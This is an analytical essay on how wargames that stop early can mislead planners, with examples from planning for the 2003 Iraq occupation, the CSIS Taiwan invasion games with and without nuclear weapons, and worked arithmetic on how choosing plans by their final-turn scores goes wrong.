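Real deadlines are also less precise than those in Payne's scenarios. A ruler who fears a coup does not know its date. Suppose that on every turn steady play has a 5 percent chance of winning and a gamble has a 25 percent chance, and that q is the probability of a coup before the next turn. Playing steadily now and gambling on the next turn wins with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − q) × 0.25, which is better than gambling at once only if q is below about 16 percent. An uncertain deadline can therefore lead a ruler to gamble sooner, although one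 who thinks a coup unlikely in any given week will wait.

The opponent can sometimes remove such a leader's reason to gamble by offering a settlement. If the leader values victory at 1 and overthrow at 0, a settlement worth more than 0.25 to the leader, perhaps because it guarantees safe exile, is better than the drastic move. Payne's winner-take-all rules did not allow such an offer, so a model that was ahead near the deadline could only try to predict the strike or escalate first.

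## Campaign games that stop when the capital falls

A campaign game can mislead its sponsor by stopping before a hard part of the war begins, even if no player knows which turn is last. The fall of the enemy's capital is an obvious place to stop a game about an invasion.

The rules of such a game cover movement, supply and combat, and players win by taking certain cities and destroying certain enemy units. Nobody plays the local police or the officials who keep the water running, and the umpires have no table for how many soldiers it takes to stop looting. The game ends when the capital falls, so an army that takes it on day 21 never has to govern it. In the formula V = S + W, the whole cost of the occupation is in W.

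When the game ends with the capital's fall, several choices seem to have no drawbacks. A small force is easier to ship and supply, and if it can win the battles, players have no reason to send more troops. A fast advance gives the enemy less time to react. Driving past enemy fighters saves days, and those fighters can do little harm before the game ends. An enemy army that falls apart counts as beaten, even if its soldiers have gone home with their rifles and are no longer available to help the occupier keep order.

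Suppose a game gives 100 points for taking the capital and deducts one point for each day of fighting and one for every hundred casualties. A fast plan takes the capital in 21 days with 500 casualties and leaves 10,000 enemy fighters behind. A careful plan takes 35 days with 1,000 casualties but leaves only 2,000 fighters. The fast plan scores 74 and the careful one 55.

If play continues for a year and the occupier loses a point a month for every thousand fighters at large, the fast plan loses another 120 points and finishes at −46, while the careful plan loses 24 and finishes at 31. The careful plan takes the lead in less than two and a half months.

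That result holds only if the fighters keep fighting. If h is the chance that they all go home when the capital falls, the careful plan saves an average of 96(1 − h) points over the year. The fast plan is still better if h is above about 80 percent. A planner who is certain that resistance will end with the regime would choose the fast plan no matter how long the game lasted.

### Which plans went past Baghdad

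US-led forces took Baghdad in April 2003, about three weeks after invading Iraq. Looters then wrecked buildings that the coalition had taken care to spare, and by May an insurgency was growing. *After Saddam* (2008), a study for the US Army by the research organization RAND, found that several headquarters had planned for the aftermath and that one staff had gamed it, so the outcome can't be blamed simply on planners who had played the war only as far as Baghdad.

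| Plan or game | Date | What it covered after the fall of Baghdad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desert Crossing, a US Central Command seminar | 1999 | Its whole subject was Iraq after Saddam Hussein |
| Brookings Institution game | October 2002 | Who should rule, but not the occupation |
| Internal Look, a Central Command exercise | December 2002 | Observers found no detailed postwar planning in the war plans |
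| Wargames by the land command's staff | January–February 2003 | Collapse of the government, and disorder |
| ECLIPSE II, the land command's postwar plan | Last draft April 12, 2003 | Security and services, with Iraqi officials still at work |
| IRAQI RECONSTRUCTION, Central Command's postwar plan | Late April 2003 | Seven areas of work, with no extra troops |

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, divided the war into four phases. Phase III was the main fighting and Phase IV was everything after it. In December 2001 the commander, General Tommy Franks, told President Bush that Phase IV would be the longest and take years. But Franks saw it as mainly someone else's job. In his memoirs, he describes telling officials in Washington to attend to "the day after" while he attended to "the day of." He focused on the war up to the end of Phase III and retired soon after that.

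Observers at Internal Look pointed out part of the problem, a gap in the war plans for the postwar period. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered a new headquarters, Task Force IV, to plan for that period. It started work in January 2003 under a one-star general, whom Central Command's main planners outranked. The military disbanded it before the end of March.

The land command, which would direct the ground war, tested its own plan in early 2003. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson ran a team that looked for the plan's weaknesses. Some of the staff concluded that the campaign would work against its own purpose, because it aimed to destroy all the regime's means of controlling the country and a quick victory would leave nobody in control. They warned of terrorists crossing the border, rising crime and attacks by former members of the regime. They also listed what the plan needed,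 including control of the borders and guards for important sites.

The land commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, heard this in February and left the combat plan as it was. The Iraqi army was still the greatest immediate threat, and he did not have enough troops to fight it and position forces for an occupation at the same time. He accepted the risk after the fighting rather than during it, and had his staff write ECLIPSE II as a sequel. A truncated game does not explain this planning failure, because the staff had played on past the fall of the capital and given a fairly accurate warning, but McKiernan had already committed his troops elsewhere.

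ECLIPSE II's planners wrongly expected Iraqi officials to go on running local services. In working out how many brigades they would need to keep order, they also assumed an effective local police force and counted only the troops already on hand. In the terms of the example, they extended the game but kept h high.

Moylan, a US Army colonel, was harsher in *War Termination Planning for Operations DESERT STORM and IRAQI FREEDOM* (2005), a Naval War College paper arguing that nobody planned for the end of either war with Iraq. For 2003, RAND's account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the planners and names their plans. But the people who needed those plans got them late. The Joint Staff ordered Central Command to produce a Phase IV plan and received only a concept, according to a 2006 study that U.S. Joint Forces Command (2010) released in part. Other government departments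 therefore had no plan to review before April 2003.

### What the free choices cost in Iraq

The shortage of soldiers was clearest in Baghdad. RAND estimates that the Army could put at most 15,000 soldiers on the streets of a city of 6.2 million people, or 2.4 for every thousand residents. Peacekeepers in Kosovo had started with 20 per thousand. At that rate, Baghdad alone would have needed 124,000 soldiers, and the whole country about 500,000.

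Under Franks's plan, troops would keep arriving after the fighting, perhaps up to 250,000, until the goals of Phase IV had been met. But when American soldiers entered Baghdad, he and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld halted the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements without consulting the planning staffs. They treated the capture of the capital as the endpoint, as in the campaign games, even though this was a real war and the written plan continued past it.

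The speed of the advance left units in the wrong places, so the land command had to move much of its force around the country in late April and early May to provide even minimal security. Retired Lieutenant General Jay Garner, who led the civilian reconstruction office, had planned to start work in Basra as soon as troops secured it. About a week before the invasion, he learned that most troops would go straight to Baghdad instead of staying in the rear to provide security.

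Speed may also have contributed less to the victory than many people thought. *U.S. Military Operations in Iraq* (Phillips, Lauth and Schenck, 2006) summarizes a 2005 conference at which one speaker examined the claim that the rapid advance had saved Iraq's oil fields from sabotage. In the southern field at Rumaylah, the Iraqis had rigged only 22 of 250 wells and blew up nine. They held the northern fields until late in the war and did not destroy them either. The speaker concluded that Saddam Hussein had chosen not to destroy the fields. If so, a game that credits speed with saving the wells overstates S and also ignores W.

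One of Franks's goals for Phase III was "regime forces defeated or capitulated." A division could meet this goal by surrendering in good order or by its soldiers going home. But Central Command's planners were counting on surrendered Iraqi units to help keep order in Phase IV, and only divisions that stayed together could do that. Most of the army went home, and on May 23 the occupation authority formally dissolved it, although the military had planned to reform it.

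Not everyone thinks more soldiers would have helped. Another speaker at the 2005 conference argued that small American teams working with local allies cause less resentment, and that the United States had made a mistake by sending in large numbers of its own troops after the first victories in Afghanistan and Iraq. RAND agrees about the resentment, but thinks the United States had enough soldiers in Iraq for Iraqis to resent and too few to impose order. A campaign game that ends when the capital falls can't help settle this dispute, which is about what happens afterwards.

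### Two games about what came next

Four years before the invasion, Central Command had studied the aftermath that its later exercises neglected. After the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, General Anthony Zinni, then its commander, noticed that he had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none to rebuild the country. He responded with Desert Crossing, which the Hoover Institution's wargame archive describes as a seminar on June 28–30, 1999, with more than 70 participants from bodies such as the State Department, the National Security Council and the CIA. They discussed a draft plan phase by phase instead of making moves against an opponent.

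*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) describes the Desert Crossing report's warnings that rival factions might bid for power and that Iraq could split along religious or ethnic lines. Securing the borders and restoring order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or as a foreign creation. Some groups expected a period of bloodshed in which factions tried to eliminate their enemies. According to passages quoted in History News Network's *"Desert Crossing" 1999 Assumed 400,000 Troops and Still a Mess*, the exile groups would need a great deal of help to become credible inside Iraq, yet the occupation authority later relied heavily on exiles.

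The seminar assumed a force of 400,000, about 240,000 more than Rumsfeld approved for the invasion. Thomas Blanton, who directed the archive that obtained the report, concluded in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops. The seminar could not show this, because its participants listed what could go wrong without playing out what 400,000 soldiers could have done about it. Besides more troops, Zinni wanted civilian offices in all 18 provinces, whereas the actual occupation authority had almost no presence outside Baghdad.

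The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran its game on October 23, 2002, with former senior officials and officers as the American decision-makers. Pollack and Indyk (2002), in *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq*, report that the Americans won the war but could not agree on who should replace Saddam. Some wanted Iraqi exiles, some wanted defecting generals, and others wanted an American military occupation. When a general in the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, offered to remove Saddam himself, the players turned him down because they had not settled what would follow.

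The game reached the question of succession, but Pollack and Indyk describe no play of the occupation, and this shows in the players' decisions. Outside Baghdad, the political leaders chose a quick assault over a slow siege, at an estimated cost of 1,000 American and 5,000 to 10,000 Iraqi civilian casualties, assuming that finishing off the regime would solve most of their other problems. They also sided with Turkey against the Kurds in northern Iraq, assuming that they could persuade the Turkish army to leave once Saddam had gone. They never had to do so, because that would have come after the war ended.

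Even so, the nearly 300,000 troops in the game were stretched thin. The scenario also made their work easier by understating the problem of Iraqi units bypassed in the advance.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Desert Crossing may have been forgotten. Zinni retired in 2000, and when war looked likely, he called Central Command and told the staff to revisit Desert Crossing. They answered that they had never heard of it. Victor Renuart, an Air Force general who became Central Command's director of operations, said instead that the planners considered its conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armored divisions, and the planners preferred one, supported by light infantry. Both accounts may be true of different offices.

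Nobody was responsible for postwar planning either. Zinni had asked the State Department and other civilian agencies to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, but they were not interested. During 2002 and early 2003 several agencies studied the postwar period, but the most senior officials in Washington did not make them combine their work. The war plan was so secret that civilian agencies had no part in writing it.

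By early 2003 the government had plenty of warnings. The Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute had listed 135 tasks an occupier of Iraq would have to carry out, and marked which should fall to soldiers and which to civilians. But no senior official believed the list would be needed. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told Congress in February that it was hard to conceive of needing more troops to stabilize Iraq than to conquer it. A small force looked sufficient only if Iraqis welcomed the soldiers and the ministries kept working, as senior officials expected.

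Vietnam is an older example of officials who were warned and went ahead. During the 1960s the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of games called SIGMA about a widening war there. The catalog entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes one that ran from April 6 to 9, 1964, with three teams of about 15 players each and two moves. According to the Hoover Institution's account of a 2024 discussion of the series, the games indicated that the United States might have to send as many as 500,000 troops and would face deep discontent at home, both of which later happened.

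Senior officials saw these findings firsthand, because the players included President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler. Mark Moyar, a historian at the discussion, argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be far worse, because other Asian countries would then fall to communism.

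If Moyar is right, even an accurate game about the war would not have changed the decision. Suppose Johnson valued the war at −50 and withdrawal at −80. If a game had lowered his value for the war to −70, he would still have preferred it to withdrawal. To change his choice, somebody would also have had to play out withdrawal and show that it was less disastrous than he feared.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming program, sensibly warned the audience against judging games by whether their predictions came true. Hoover holds records of six SIGMA games, which included so many imagined events that some were likely to match what happened. The games are better evidence of what senior officials had considered than of wargames' ability to predict events.

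### How far short games did harm

Professor Douglas Lovelace of the Strategic Studies Institute described two schools of thought at the 2005 conference. One held that better planning could have made the occupation of Iraq manageable, and the other that much of the trouble was inevitable. RAND concedes that "counterfactuals like this lie beyond proof" but thinks it highly likely that Iraq would have been more manageable if officials had planned for the worst cases.

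Longer games might not have helped, even if better planning would have. Desert Crossing dealt only with the aftermath, and the land command's staff predicted much of the disorder, but neither the game nor the predictions changed the plan. Some of the damage also came from decisions that a prewar game could hardly have included. Joint Forces Command's study found that the handover after the fighting did not follow the military's plan. On April 16 the military suddenly sped up the transition, and on May 28 it ordered another headquarters, which had expected to return to Europe first, to take over from the land command immediately. The change took place in mid-June.

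Commanders can neglect what follows the fighting even without learning to do so from a wargame. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended the ground war against Iraq after 100 hours, with Kuwait liberated. Moylan quotes Central Command's foreign policy adviser as saying, "We never did have a plan to terminate the war." General Norman Schwarzkopf went to the ceasefire talks with little guidance and let the Iraqis keep flying helicopters, including armed ones, which they used against rebels. Baghdad had not fallen, but the military had met its stated objectives and had not planned beyond them.

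Short games probably did harm in one way. Staffs discover who is responsible for what by acting together, and the headquarters that would fight the war and run the country had not rehearsed the change from fighting to governing enough to notice that they disagreed about it. On April 15 the land command was ready to run Iraq and did not expect to leave soon. A week later the Army's V Corps, which had led the advance on Baghdad, still expected to return to Europe for several months before taking charge. If both headquarters had played the first month of occupation, each would probably have learned what the other expected. The Joint Forces Command study recommends rehearsing Phase IV before combat begins.

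A rehearsal might also have shown that the planners depended on Iraqi police, but only if Control had been willing to remove the police from the game. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded V Corps, said afterwards that he had not expected everything below the regime to collapse with it. An umpire who also didn't expect this would have left the police at their posts, and the exercise would have confirmed the plan.

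### Exercises since Iraq

The military calls this work consolidation of gains, which means turning a temporary success in battle into lasting conditions that allow a civilian government to take over. Putnam, a US Army officer, argued in *The Joint Force Remains Ill-Prepared to Consolidate Gains* (2023) that the armed services had still not prepared for it. The Army's operations manual had a chapter on the subject, and the Joint Staff acknowledged in a 2018 paper the need to "follow through" after combat. But the services' two main shared manuals, on operations and on planning, left it out, even after the planning manual's December 2020 update.

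Putnam recommended making consolidation a mandatory part of joint training exercises, which suggests that commanders could leave it out at the time. He did not count how many did so, and manuals and exercises may have changed since January 2023. He also blamed a Defense Department directive that gives the State Department the lead in stabilizing a defeated country. In his view, this encourages officers to think of governing as a civilian task, although the Army ended up doing it in Germany, Japan and Iraq.

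He admits that his proposal would need training time, most of which already goes to preparing for combat on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere at once. An exercise director with five days could easily meet the requirement by fighting for four of them and opening a separate scenario on the fifth, set a month after the surrender, with a starting position the umpires wrote in advance. But then a commander who drove past 10,000 fighters on day two would never meet them again. For the occupation to test the campaign, Control has to start it from the position the players left, including the fighters they bypassed and the police who went home.

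## Campaign games that stop before a long or nuclear war

A game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might stop when the war it represents has months left, or when the losing side is about to use nuclear weapons. A team led by Mark Cancian at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published two versions of such a game, the first without nuclear weapons and the second with them.

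### Three weeks without nuclear weapons

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran their game 24 times to test whether an invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would succeed. Each turn covered 3.5 days, so that a run could be finished in one day and still get past the point where the best missiles run out. Most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks. The American invasion of Okinawa, a much smaller island, took nearly three months, and the team expects a full campaign on Taiwan to take months too.

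China lost in most scenarios. The team ran three games of the scenario it thought most likely. In each, Chinese troops got ashore but could not build up supplies, because American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces sank at least 90 percent of the landing fleet. Two of these games were effectively decided within ten days. In the third, Chinese troops captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it, and their position was hopeless by day 21.

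Cancian and colleagues judged each run by whether Taiwan would keep governing itself, and reported American losses and the damage to Taiwan's economy separately. If the result was unclear when the players went home, the staff sometimes played a few more turns. They then classed the run as a Chinese victory, a Chinese defeat or one of three kinds of stalemate. A Chinese victory meant that Chinese troops outnumbered the defenders and held enough ports and airfields to bring in the rest of their army, although conquering the island might take many more months. The staff played only two runs through to complete conquest.

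These categories work as a rough terminal value because they replace months of fighting with a judgment about who would win. That judgment is probably reliable when the invaders have no ships and no working port, but much less so in a stalemate, where the result may depend on whether Chinese engineers can repair a port faster than American aircraft can bomb it.

Neither side in the game could use nuclear weapons. Insinna and Katz (2022), in *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*, quote Becca Wasser, a wargame specialist who played it, as saying that this "makes a ton of sense" because games have to be narrow to be manageable. But the rule also meant that players did not have to consider whether a conventional attack might provoke a nuclear one.

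### The same invasion with nuclear weapons

Cancian (2024), in *Confronting Armageddon*, reports 15 runs of the second version. Turns still covered 3.5 days, and the war began in much the same way, with Japan neutral unless attacked but letting American forces use their bases there. The other main rules changed:

| Rule | 2023 game | 2024 game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of the invasion | 2026 | 2028, with updated forces and missile stocks |
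| Nuclear weapons | None | Both sides have them, and China has to ready its warheads during the war |
| Conventional combat | More detailed rules | Simplified rules |
| Ceasefires | No bargaining rules | Either side can offer terms after every turn |
| End of a run | Usually after about six turns, with a judgment by the staff | When both sides accept terms or fight a general nuclear war |
| What varied between runs | Many assumptions, such as Japan's role and missile stocks | American permission to strike mainland China, and the type of Chinese nuclear force |

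Each team could offer one of four sets of terms or write its own. The four were a surrender by Chinese troops on Taiwan, a staged withdrawal in which China got its prisoners back, a Chinese enclave on the ground the troops held, and a US departure from the area. A staged withdrawal would give Taiwan nearly everything a surrender would, but China's leaders could present it as the planned end of a punitive expedition.

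The players acted as regional commanders, who could recommend a nuclear strike but not order one. The control team played both governments and approved every request, though the players did not know it would. They did know that failure "would carry national and personal consequences." These rules make nuclear use more likely, so the results do not show how often it would happen in a real war, as Cancian stresses. They are better evidence of when a commander might ask for it.

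In 12 of the 15 runs, the China team reached a crisis, usually between the third and fifth weeks. It had lost so many ships that it could no longer supply the troops ashore, and it expected a defeat that might bring down the Communist Party. What the team did next decided how the war ended:

| China team's choice in the crisis | Staged withdrawal | Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed, prewar status restored | Chinese enclave | General nuclear war |
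| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear attack on a target (5 runs) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear attack (7 runs) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In two of the first five runs, the China team set off nuclear weapons, but only high in the atmosphere to disrupt electronics or as a test. Of the three runs without a Chinese crisis, two ended in an enclave and one had no settlement when play stopped.

The seven attacks were deadline gambles in which the collapse of the invasion set the deadline. Going by these few results, and assuming the restored status quo is no better for China than a withdrawal, the gamble is worthwhile only if China would gain more from an enclave than it would lose in a nuclear war. That could not be true for any country, but a leader who expects to be overthrown after any defeat might see it that way.

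These teams gambled in a position much like the one that the 2023 game scored as a Chinese defeat, with the landing fleet mostly destroyed and the survivors confined to a small area. Cancian and colleagues noted that the main difficulty at this point would be finding acceptable terms for ending the war, rather than defeating the remaining invaders. The runs stopped there, so the players did not have to negotiate an end to the war.

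Leaving nuclear weapons out of the 2023 game mattered more than usually stopping it after three weeks. Five of the seven Chinese nuclear attacks came between days 12 and 21, within that period, and the other two came on days 31 and 36. The short horizon would have missed more of the peaceful endings, because four of the five staged withdrawals came after day 21.

### Judging the war by its first week

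By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, including two aircraft carriers. If the game had stopped there, it would have looked like a Chinese victory. Several American teams thought China had won, but most teams that kept fighting found that their position improved as China ran short of ships.

Two teams did not wait. One offered China an enclave, which China accepted because it thought its own fleet was about to be destroyed. The other launched more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces on day 8, hoping China would give in. China retaliated, several million American civilians died, and the United States conceded an enclave anyway. Both teams had judged the rest of the war from a score that was about to change. A few more turns in training would have shown them this, which is why Cancian recommends wargames with heavy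 early losses.

### Which advice changed

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional strikes on mainland China | Do not plan on them, because the president may refuse permission | Do not rule them out, and prepare plans with and without them |
| Terms for ending the war | Not among the main recommendations | Work out face-saving terms with allies beforehand |
| Heavy early losses | Be ready to keep fighting | Prepare leaders for them so that they do not panic |
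| American first use of nuclear weapons | Unnecessary | Avoid it |
| Japan | Strengthen ties, because the bases there are essential | Also agree on what happens after a nuclear attack |
| Nuclear arsenal | Not studied | Build nothing beyond current plans, but prepare limited strikes on Chinese forces |

The advice about mainland strikes changed most. In the 2024 runs, China teams treated conventional attacks on ports and airfields as an escalation but never seriously considered a nuclear reply. This is useful evidence about the weeks the game covered, though only about a quarter of the China players were experts on the country. Cancian adds that such strikes could anger the Chinese public and prolong the war, which a run that ended with a ceasefire in the fifth week could not test.

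The advice about Japan became more cautious because teams playing Japan changed their minds during the war. Before any nuclear attack, some were more eager than the Americans to strike the mainland. After one, several said they would close their bases unless Washington found a way to end the war. In one run, the Japan team persuaded a divided American team to accept an enclave. The 2023 game could vary Japan's role between runs, but it had no nuclear attack that might make Japan withdraw its support partway through.

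The recommendation to prepare limited nuclear strikes has the weakest support. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists four choices for a country whose opponent has used nuclear weapons: escalate, reduce the fighting without giving up its aims, concede the issue, or carry on as before. In the CSIS runs, carrying on with conventional war succeeded only in the two where China had detonated its weapons high in the atmosphere or as a test, without attacking a target. Attacks on Chinese cities, or on military targets inside them, led to general nuclear war all three times.

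Only one American team responded by attacking the Chinese troops on Taiwan, using ten nuclear weapons. The team destroyed the invasion force and got the best settlement of any team that faced a nuclear attack on a target. But China nearly struck again, and agreed to stop only after the United States promised not to recognize Taiwan's independence. Cancian calls this kind of strike the best nuclear option, but a single run is weak evidence for that. The game also had no Taiwanese team to object to the use of nuclear weapons on Taiwan, and it ended before the effects of the strike were played out.

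### After the ceasefire

Cancian writes that the final political result "would depend on actions taken after the point at which gameplay ended." Every set of terms assumed further negotiations, which nobody played. The team also left out the economic and political consequences, which "would certainly be momentous" and might include the isolation of China, stronger American alliances, and more countries building nuclear weapons.

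Five runs ended with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan, and what happened next could either lead to a Chinese conquest of the island or prevent one. China could ship in troops and supplies under the ceasefire and later threaten the rest of the island, and some players expected it to take over eventually. But the United States could also station troops on Taiwan, and in one run the terms included a formal alliance and a permanent American force.

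A staged withdrawal might not be final either. The China experts who played disagreed about whether real leaders would gamble on a nuclear attack. Some thought leaders would do it to protect the regime, while others thought the party was secure enough to accept a ceasefire, rebuild its forces and invade again. Leaders who think they can try again have much less reason to gamble, but their neighbors have to prepare for another war.

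The ceasefire rules also let the war end much faster than real wars do. Players could write a note after one turn and have peace before the next, whereas the Korean War armistice talks between the United States and China took nearly two years. The researchers do not assume that a war over Taiwan would allow such slow talks. Mark Cancian told the Taipei Times (2024) that the concern was "that time will not be available when nuclear weapons are used," so the researchers want the terms ready in advance. But if talks take even a few weeks, the fighting will continue, and so will the pressure on a side that is running out of supplies.

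### Why the war might go on

According to *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, a war between the United States and China would probably last much longer than either side expects. Both countries plan to win quickly with long-range precision weapons. Each can badly damage the other but not knock it out, so both soon reach exhaustion, when they no longer have the weapons for large offensives.

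Exhaustion then gives both sides what CNAS calls sanctuary, enough safety from attack to rebuild. Fear of nuclear war also limits what each side dares to attack. Blockades and economic pressure can slow the rebuilding but not stop it. Once both sides have rearmed, they can fight again. CNAS calls a war protracted when it has gone through at least one such cycle and has lasted longer than leaders expected. The definition sets no fixed number of months.

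A war may continue after its armies are exhausted, because leaders and the public may not know how badly it is going or may refuse to accept it. Military planners call the point at which an attack can go no further its culmination, and CNAS argues that the political end of the war could come long after that point. Its main recent example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which failed to bring a quick victory in 2022 and was in its second year when CNAS published the study.

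This argument draws on history and military doctrine, and CNAS acknowledges that it is not precise enough to support detailed recommendations. Its definition of a protracted war also oddly excludes a two-year war that everyone had expected to last two years. But CNAS identifies a real gap in the research, saying that most studies of such a war have covered "only the initial days and weeks of hostilities."

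### What three weeks can hide

The CSIS games end before either side can replace the munitions it has used. In the 2024 runs, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles in the first few days, and China ran out of some ballistic missiles. In the 2023 game, Cancian and colleagues assumed about two years between ordering a munition and receiving it.

A short game therefore gives players little reason to save missiles. Some teams fired theirs as quickly as possible while others held them back, which Cancian and colleagues reasonably attribute to differences between players. But a missile left over on day 21 adds nothing to the score, even though a country might badly need it if a second round of fighting began on day 90. Firing early can still be the right choice, because sinking the landing fleet in the first ten days may prevent that second round.

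The measure of success, Taiwan's autonomy, does not reflect how long the United States would need to replace lost ships and aircraft. In the three runs of the most likely scenario, it lost between 168 and 372 combat aircraft. It was buying about 120 a year, so replacing them would take 1.4 to 3.1 years, even if it lost no more and retired none. Ships would take longer to replace. Only two American shipyards were building large surface warships, and the team estimates that replacing a dozen or more of them would take decades if the navy's normal building program continued.

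China also loses an average of 138 ships in these runs, but Cancian and colleagues expect it to rebuild faster than the United States. Even without a war, the Pentagon expected China's fleet to grow from 340 ships to 440 by 2030, while American yards were building only enough to keep the US Navy at about 290. The United States could therefore win the battle and still be the weaker side five years later. The final chapter of the 2023 study, "Victory Is Not Everything," warns of this and of a war that drags on for months or years with occasional ceasefires. The team had to estimate these consequences outside the game.

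### Games that start later

Designers can study the later part of a war by starting a game there. By Cancian's account, a Taiwan game that CNAS ran in 2022 ended with the China team setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere near Hawaii. The two exercises reported in CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) put the nuclear attack near the beginning instead. Both were set about 40 days into a war over Taiwan, with China slightly ahead in one and slightly behind in the other. In both, the organizers had China hit several American military targets with nuclear weapons at the end of the first turn, and the players then had two or three turns to respond.

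CNAS concluded that limited nuclear attacks become more attractive as a war continues, because each side has fewer conventional missiles left and one nuclear weapon can replace many of them. The two sides might exchange such attacks without destroying each other's cities. The American players disagreed sharply about whether and how to retaliate. Strikes on American allies were turning points in both exercises.

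The CSIS team had found no sign that shortages lead to nuclear use. In its 15 runs, no team used nuclear weapons to replace missiles it had run out of, because other options always remained. Both findings could be right if other options last for five weeks but not several months. The exercises cannot settle this because the organizers scripted China's attack, so they are better evidence of how Americans might respond to an attack than of why China would make one.

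The two studies also disagree about the American arsenal. CNAS suggests considering a small number of nuclear anti-ship missiles. The CSIS team recommends no new types, partly because its players never asked for any. In the only run where China used nuclear weapons against ships at sea, it needed about 50, because neither side has nuclear missiles that can follow a moving ship. Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* cites the CSIS runs as support for keeping the present arsenal. Cancian limits the finding to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States is not also fighting Russia. It should also be limited to roughly the first five weeks of a war, because no run reached the point when CNAS expects the pressure to grow.

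For one of the 24 runs in the 2023 game, the team wrote extra rules for a longer war. Taiwan began with six weeks (12 turns) of supplies, and American warships could bring in more. Some units that ran out of supplies fought at half strength. These rules made logistics part of the game, whereas in a three-week run the defenders could mostly rely on their stocks.

CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios* also lists a third Taiwan game by the same team, *Lights Out?* (July 2025), about a blockade. A blockade works by running down an island's stocks of fuel and other imports, so its outcome depends on how long it lasts. A game that stopped before the stocks ran low would make almost any blockade look like a failure.

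### Why designers still choose short games

Cancian and colleagues asked whether an invasion would succeed, and the early fighting at sea may be enough to settle that. An army that has lost 90 percent of its landing ships and holds no working port cannot conquer Taiwan, whatever happens in the fourth month. They also warn against drawing conclusions about anything outside a game's scope, such as what Chinese control of Taiwan would mean for the defense of Japan.

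Short games also leave time for more runs. The team rejected games lasting several days because it could not have run 24 of them. It would have learned less about the variety of possible outcomes from a few long games that took the same effort. Outcomes varied widely in the 2024 results, where runs in which China attacked at a similar point in the war ended in anything from a limited settlement to a nuclear war.

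The further a game goes, the more it depends on the umpires' guesses. If umpires had a 95 percent chance of getting the general situation right on each turn and never corrected a mistake, their chance of still being right would be 74 percent after six turns of 3.5 days and 7 percent after 52 turns, or six months. Real umpires can correct some of their mistakes, and others cancel out, but a long game also requires guesses about elections, factories and allies, for which nobody has good tables. CNAS set its exercises around day 40 partly for this reason, calling a scenario six months to a year into such a war "analytically fraught." It acknowledged that 40 days might not look like a long war.

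This is a good reason to make only modest claims about the fourth month, but a score on day 21 is still not a reliable measure of how the war ends. The 2023 game's main military finding held up well when the team added nuclear weapons, since the invasion was failing in 12 of the 15 runs. But six of those 12 ended with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan or a general nuclear war.

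## How advice comes to fit the length of the exercise

A short game can mislead planners when they use its score to choose a plan. They draw up several courses of action, play each one against an opponent, compare the scores at the final turn and recommend the highest-scoring plan. Even if they do this carefully, they can recommend a plan that suits a ten-turn war better than the war they expect.

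Suppose plan A scores 100 points by turn 10, when the game ends, and plan B scores 70. Plan A leaves Blue defending a long front, where it would lose 6 points a turn from then on, while plan B leaves it a short front, where it would lose 1 point a turn.

| Turns after the game stops | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 82 | 67 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | −20 | 50 |

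A's lead shrinks by 5 points a turn, so the plans are tied six turns after the game stops, and B leads from the seventh turn on.

Planners don't know how long the war will last, but if costs are steady they need only the expected number of further turns. This is p/(1 − p), where p is the continuation probability, the chance after each turn that another follows. Plan B is better if p is above 6/7, or about 86 percent, which corresponds to 6 expected further turns. Ranking the plans at turn 10 treats p as zero.

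An officer may correctly report that plan A beat plan B by 30 points in the game, but a commander who concludes that A is the better plan is also making an assumption about the length of the war, perhaps without noticing.

### Searching harder

Comparing more plans can make the advice worse. Suppose that, across all the plans a staff might think of, the score S has a standard deviation of 8 points and the later consequences W have one of 20. Both average zero, so a plan picked at random has an expected total value of zero. Suppose also that S and W are jointly normal with a correlation r of −0.5, so high-scoring plans tend to leave worse positions.

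Let m be the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The plan that wins the comparison has a score m standard deviations above average, or 8m points. When two quantities are jointly normal, a plan one standard deviation above average on the first is, on average, r standard deviations above average on the second. The winner's later consequences are therefore 20rm, and its whole value is

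V = 8m + 20rm = (8 + 20r)m.

With r at −0.5, this is −2m.

| Plans compared | m | Score S | Later consequences W | Whole value V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | +6.8 | −8.5 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +12.3 | −15.4 | −3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +20.1 | −25.1 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +25.9 | −32.4 | −6.5 |

The planners see only the score column, which improves with every extra plan they try. If they could rank the same ten plans by V, the best would be worth about 27 points on average, about 30 more than the plan they choose by S.

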